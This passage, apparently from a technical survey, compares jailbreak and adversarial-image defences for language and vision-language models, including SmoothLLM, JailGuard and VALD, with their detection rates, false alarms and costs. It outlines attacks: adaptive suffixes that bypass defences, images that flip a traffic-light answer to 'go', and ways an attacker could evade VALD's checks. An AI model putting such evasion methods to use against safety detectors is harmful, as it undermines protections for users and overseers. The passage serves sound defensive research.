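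Robey's group also tried an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM's character edits have no gradient, so the group attacked a differentiable stand-in and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. They worked no better than suffixes built for the undefended model. As with image defences, this may mean that the attack was weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent language-model defences with adaptive attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time.

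### JailGuard

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, use disagreement between the answers as the alarm, much as a consistency detector does for images. JailGuard makes eight altered copies of a prompt, collects the model's answers and turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. It then computes the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ of every pair of answers, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Dividing each row of similarities by its total gives a distribution Qᵢ, which describes how answer i relates to all eight. JailGuard flags the prompt if

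D(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) ≥ θ for any two answers i and j

where D is the KL divergence and θ is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images. It also flags the prompt if every answer is a refusal, since eight refusals would look perfectly consistent.

Suppose seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.5 to them. The largest divergence is about 0.126, so JailGuard raises an alarm. If the similarity is 0.8, the divergence is about 0.012 and the prompt passes.

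JailGuard can flag a prompt when just one copy gets a different answer, which helps explain how it catches fluent attacks that get through SmoothLLM's vote. If an edit breaks a fluent jailbreak 20% of the time, the attack fails on at least one of eight copies 83% of the time, but on half or more of them only 6% of the time. The text attacks in Zhang's tests were mainly prompt injections and jailbreaks in ordinary language, with no GCG suffixes. The most accurate version of SmoothLLM caught 45% of these attacks, and JailGuard caught 86%.

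The table gives JailGuard's results in per cent. The tests used GPT-3.5 for text and MiniGPT-4 for images. The share of harmless image inputs that were flagged can be calculated from the other figures.

| Input | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86.1 | 86.1 | 13.8 | 80.6 |
| Images | 82.9 | 88.3 | 20.7 | 74.0 |

These results probably overstate the detector's performance, because the test data included the 70% of the data that the researchers had used to choose the thresholds and the mix of edits. Two in five test inputs were attacks. If one in 1,000 were, only 0.6% of the alarms on text would be real.

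Many false alarms come from open-ended prompts. A request to suggest names for a group of friends gets different answers every time, with or without edits. Stronger edits, like larger rotations, catch more attacks but also flag more harmless inputs. Random character edits often missed long role-play templates. Translating the prompt into another language and back caught 90% of these templates but flagged 21% of harmless prompts.

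Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who padded their prompts with repeated words to divert the edits from the important sentences. This lowered detection by at most six percentage points, from 90% to 84%. The hardest test would instead use a prompt optimised so that all the altered copies get the same answer. The evidence from a newer model, GPT-4o, is also thin, because the group tested it on only 100 attack prompts and no harmless ones.

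### What compression and resizing do to adversarial images

A vision-language model uses an image encoder, itself a neural network, to turn pixels into tokens, so attackers can use the same gradient methods as against classifiers. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, twenty gradient steps on a picture of a red traffic light changed PaliGemma 2's answer to "should I stop or go?" from "stop" to "go". Attacks that altered only a patch of the picture were so sensitive to its position that NVIDIA thinks they would probably fail as printed stickers, unless the attacker used EOT. (Image-scaling attacks are the opposite case, since shrinking the picture creates them.)

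JPEG compression and resizing almost completely disabled the attack on Qwen-VL in *Seeing No Evil*, but other changes had less consistent effects. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

| Change to the image | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 91 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 19 |
| Slight blur | 9 |
| Colour change of +10% | 85 |
| Colour change of +20% | 25 |
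| Colour change of −10% | 16 |

Changing brightness and contrast undid few of the early attacks on Inception v3, so the drop under a 10% colour change is surprising, especially as it happened in only one direction. The reported error margins are consistent with about 100 attempts per row, which is too few to explain small differences but enough to rule out chance for this drop.

Adversarial images built on substitute models and then sent to commercial systems seem more robust. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), the proposed attack remained strong against GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 after JPEG compression at quality 75. Purifying the images with a diffusion model made every attack tested less successful, but at the stronger setting it came close to generating a new image, which would be a problem for a user who asks about details.

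Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, also use open models to build their adversarial images, and report that their attack outperforms earlier ones against closed commercial models. While building each image, they average gradients over copies with different brightness and white balance. Averaging over altered copies helps attacks transfer between classifiers, and it might also help these images remain effective after colour changes like those that weakened the attack on Qwen-VL.

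Some tests on commercial models are very small. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests simple defences on GPT-4o and GPT-5 with 50 images. At that sample size, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, so only large effects would be detectable.

Compression also affects the model's ordinary answers. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) studies attacks that change how confident a model appears to be. JPEG compression at quality 50 left attackers with 38–76% of their influence and spoiled 3–36% of the model's own answers. These attackers hadn't prepared for compression, so attackers who had would probably keep more influence.

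### When stability is the warning sign

Consistency detectors assume that transforming an image changes a model's response more if the image has been attacked. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports the opposite for slight noise. CLIP is a network that matches pictures with text, and many vision-language models use its image encoder. Random noise of up to 1 or 4 brightness levels moved CLIP's internal representation of images attacked with PGD unusually little. Only stronger noise moved it a lot. The paper calls the small movement under slight noise "false stability" and treats it as the sign of an attack.

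Liu's group saw a similar pattern when they reduced the number of brightness levels in images. Images from iterative attacks on Inception v3 were more stable than clean photographs. A detector that adds slight noise and flags large changes would do worse than chance on such images. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) therefore looks at how far representations move under strong noise.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026), a recent detector for vision-language models, relies on the usual assumption but makes larger changes to the picture. It compares the encoder's representation of the picture with those of ten copies altered by cropping, masking, blur and JPEG compression. If the representations are similar enough on average, the model answers as normal. Otherwise the model gives an answer for each of the eleven versions, and VALD applies JailGuard's divergence test to the answers. If the answers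 diverge too much, a larger language model combines the details they agree on into a single answer.

Kadvil and colleagues set the first threshold so that about 95% of clean pictures pass. They say this stage may flag clean pictures but must not miss attacks. However, a threshold based only on clean pictures doesn't limit how many attacks pass. They tested VALD on three standard attacks, none designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the encoder could try to keep all eleven representations close together, using BPDA for the compression step.

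### The cost of asking again

Randomised smoothing for images needs hundreds or thousands of passes through a classifier, while SmoothLLM rarely needs more than 20 copies of a prompt. But each copy requires a complete answer, and a language model needs a pass for every token it generates, whereas a classifier needs only one pass per image. JailGuard's eight copies used up to 4,000 tokens per prompt, which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. Running the eight copies together took 1–2 seconds.

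VALD avoids most of this work for clean pictures. If 95% of them need one answer and the other 5% need eleven, the average is 1.5 answers per picture. The extra encoder work and an occasional call to the larger model add to that.

Robey's group argues that attacking takes far more queries than defending, because GCG needs about 256,000 to produce a suffix. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but when SmoothLLM uses 20 copies of a prompt, the ratio is about 13,000, or four orders of magnitude. An attacker may also reuse a successful suffix, while the defender has to query the model several times for every prompt, including harmless ones.

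SmoothLLM also lowers answer quality, because it returns an answer to a misspelt copy of the prompt. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. In Jain's experiments, paraphrasing lowered scores on a general test of answer quality by about 10–15%.

To limit the loss of quality, Robey's group suggests answering the original prompt whenever a stricter vote finds no jailbreak. They report that this preserved quality on one benchmark without weakening the defence. As worded, however, the rule would also answer the original prompt when the edits had disabled an adversarial suffix, and that answer would be jailbroken. The description probably leaves out a condition.

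JailGuard doesn't change the answers to prompts it accepts, but it flagged 14% of harmless text prompts. A chatbot that refused every flagged prompt would therefore refuse about one harmless request in seven. By comparison, feature squeezing flagged 4–8% of clean images.
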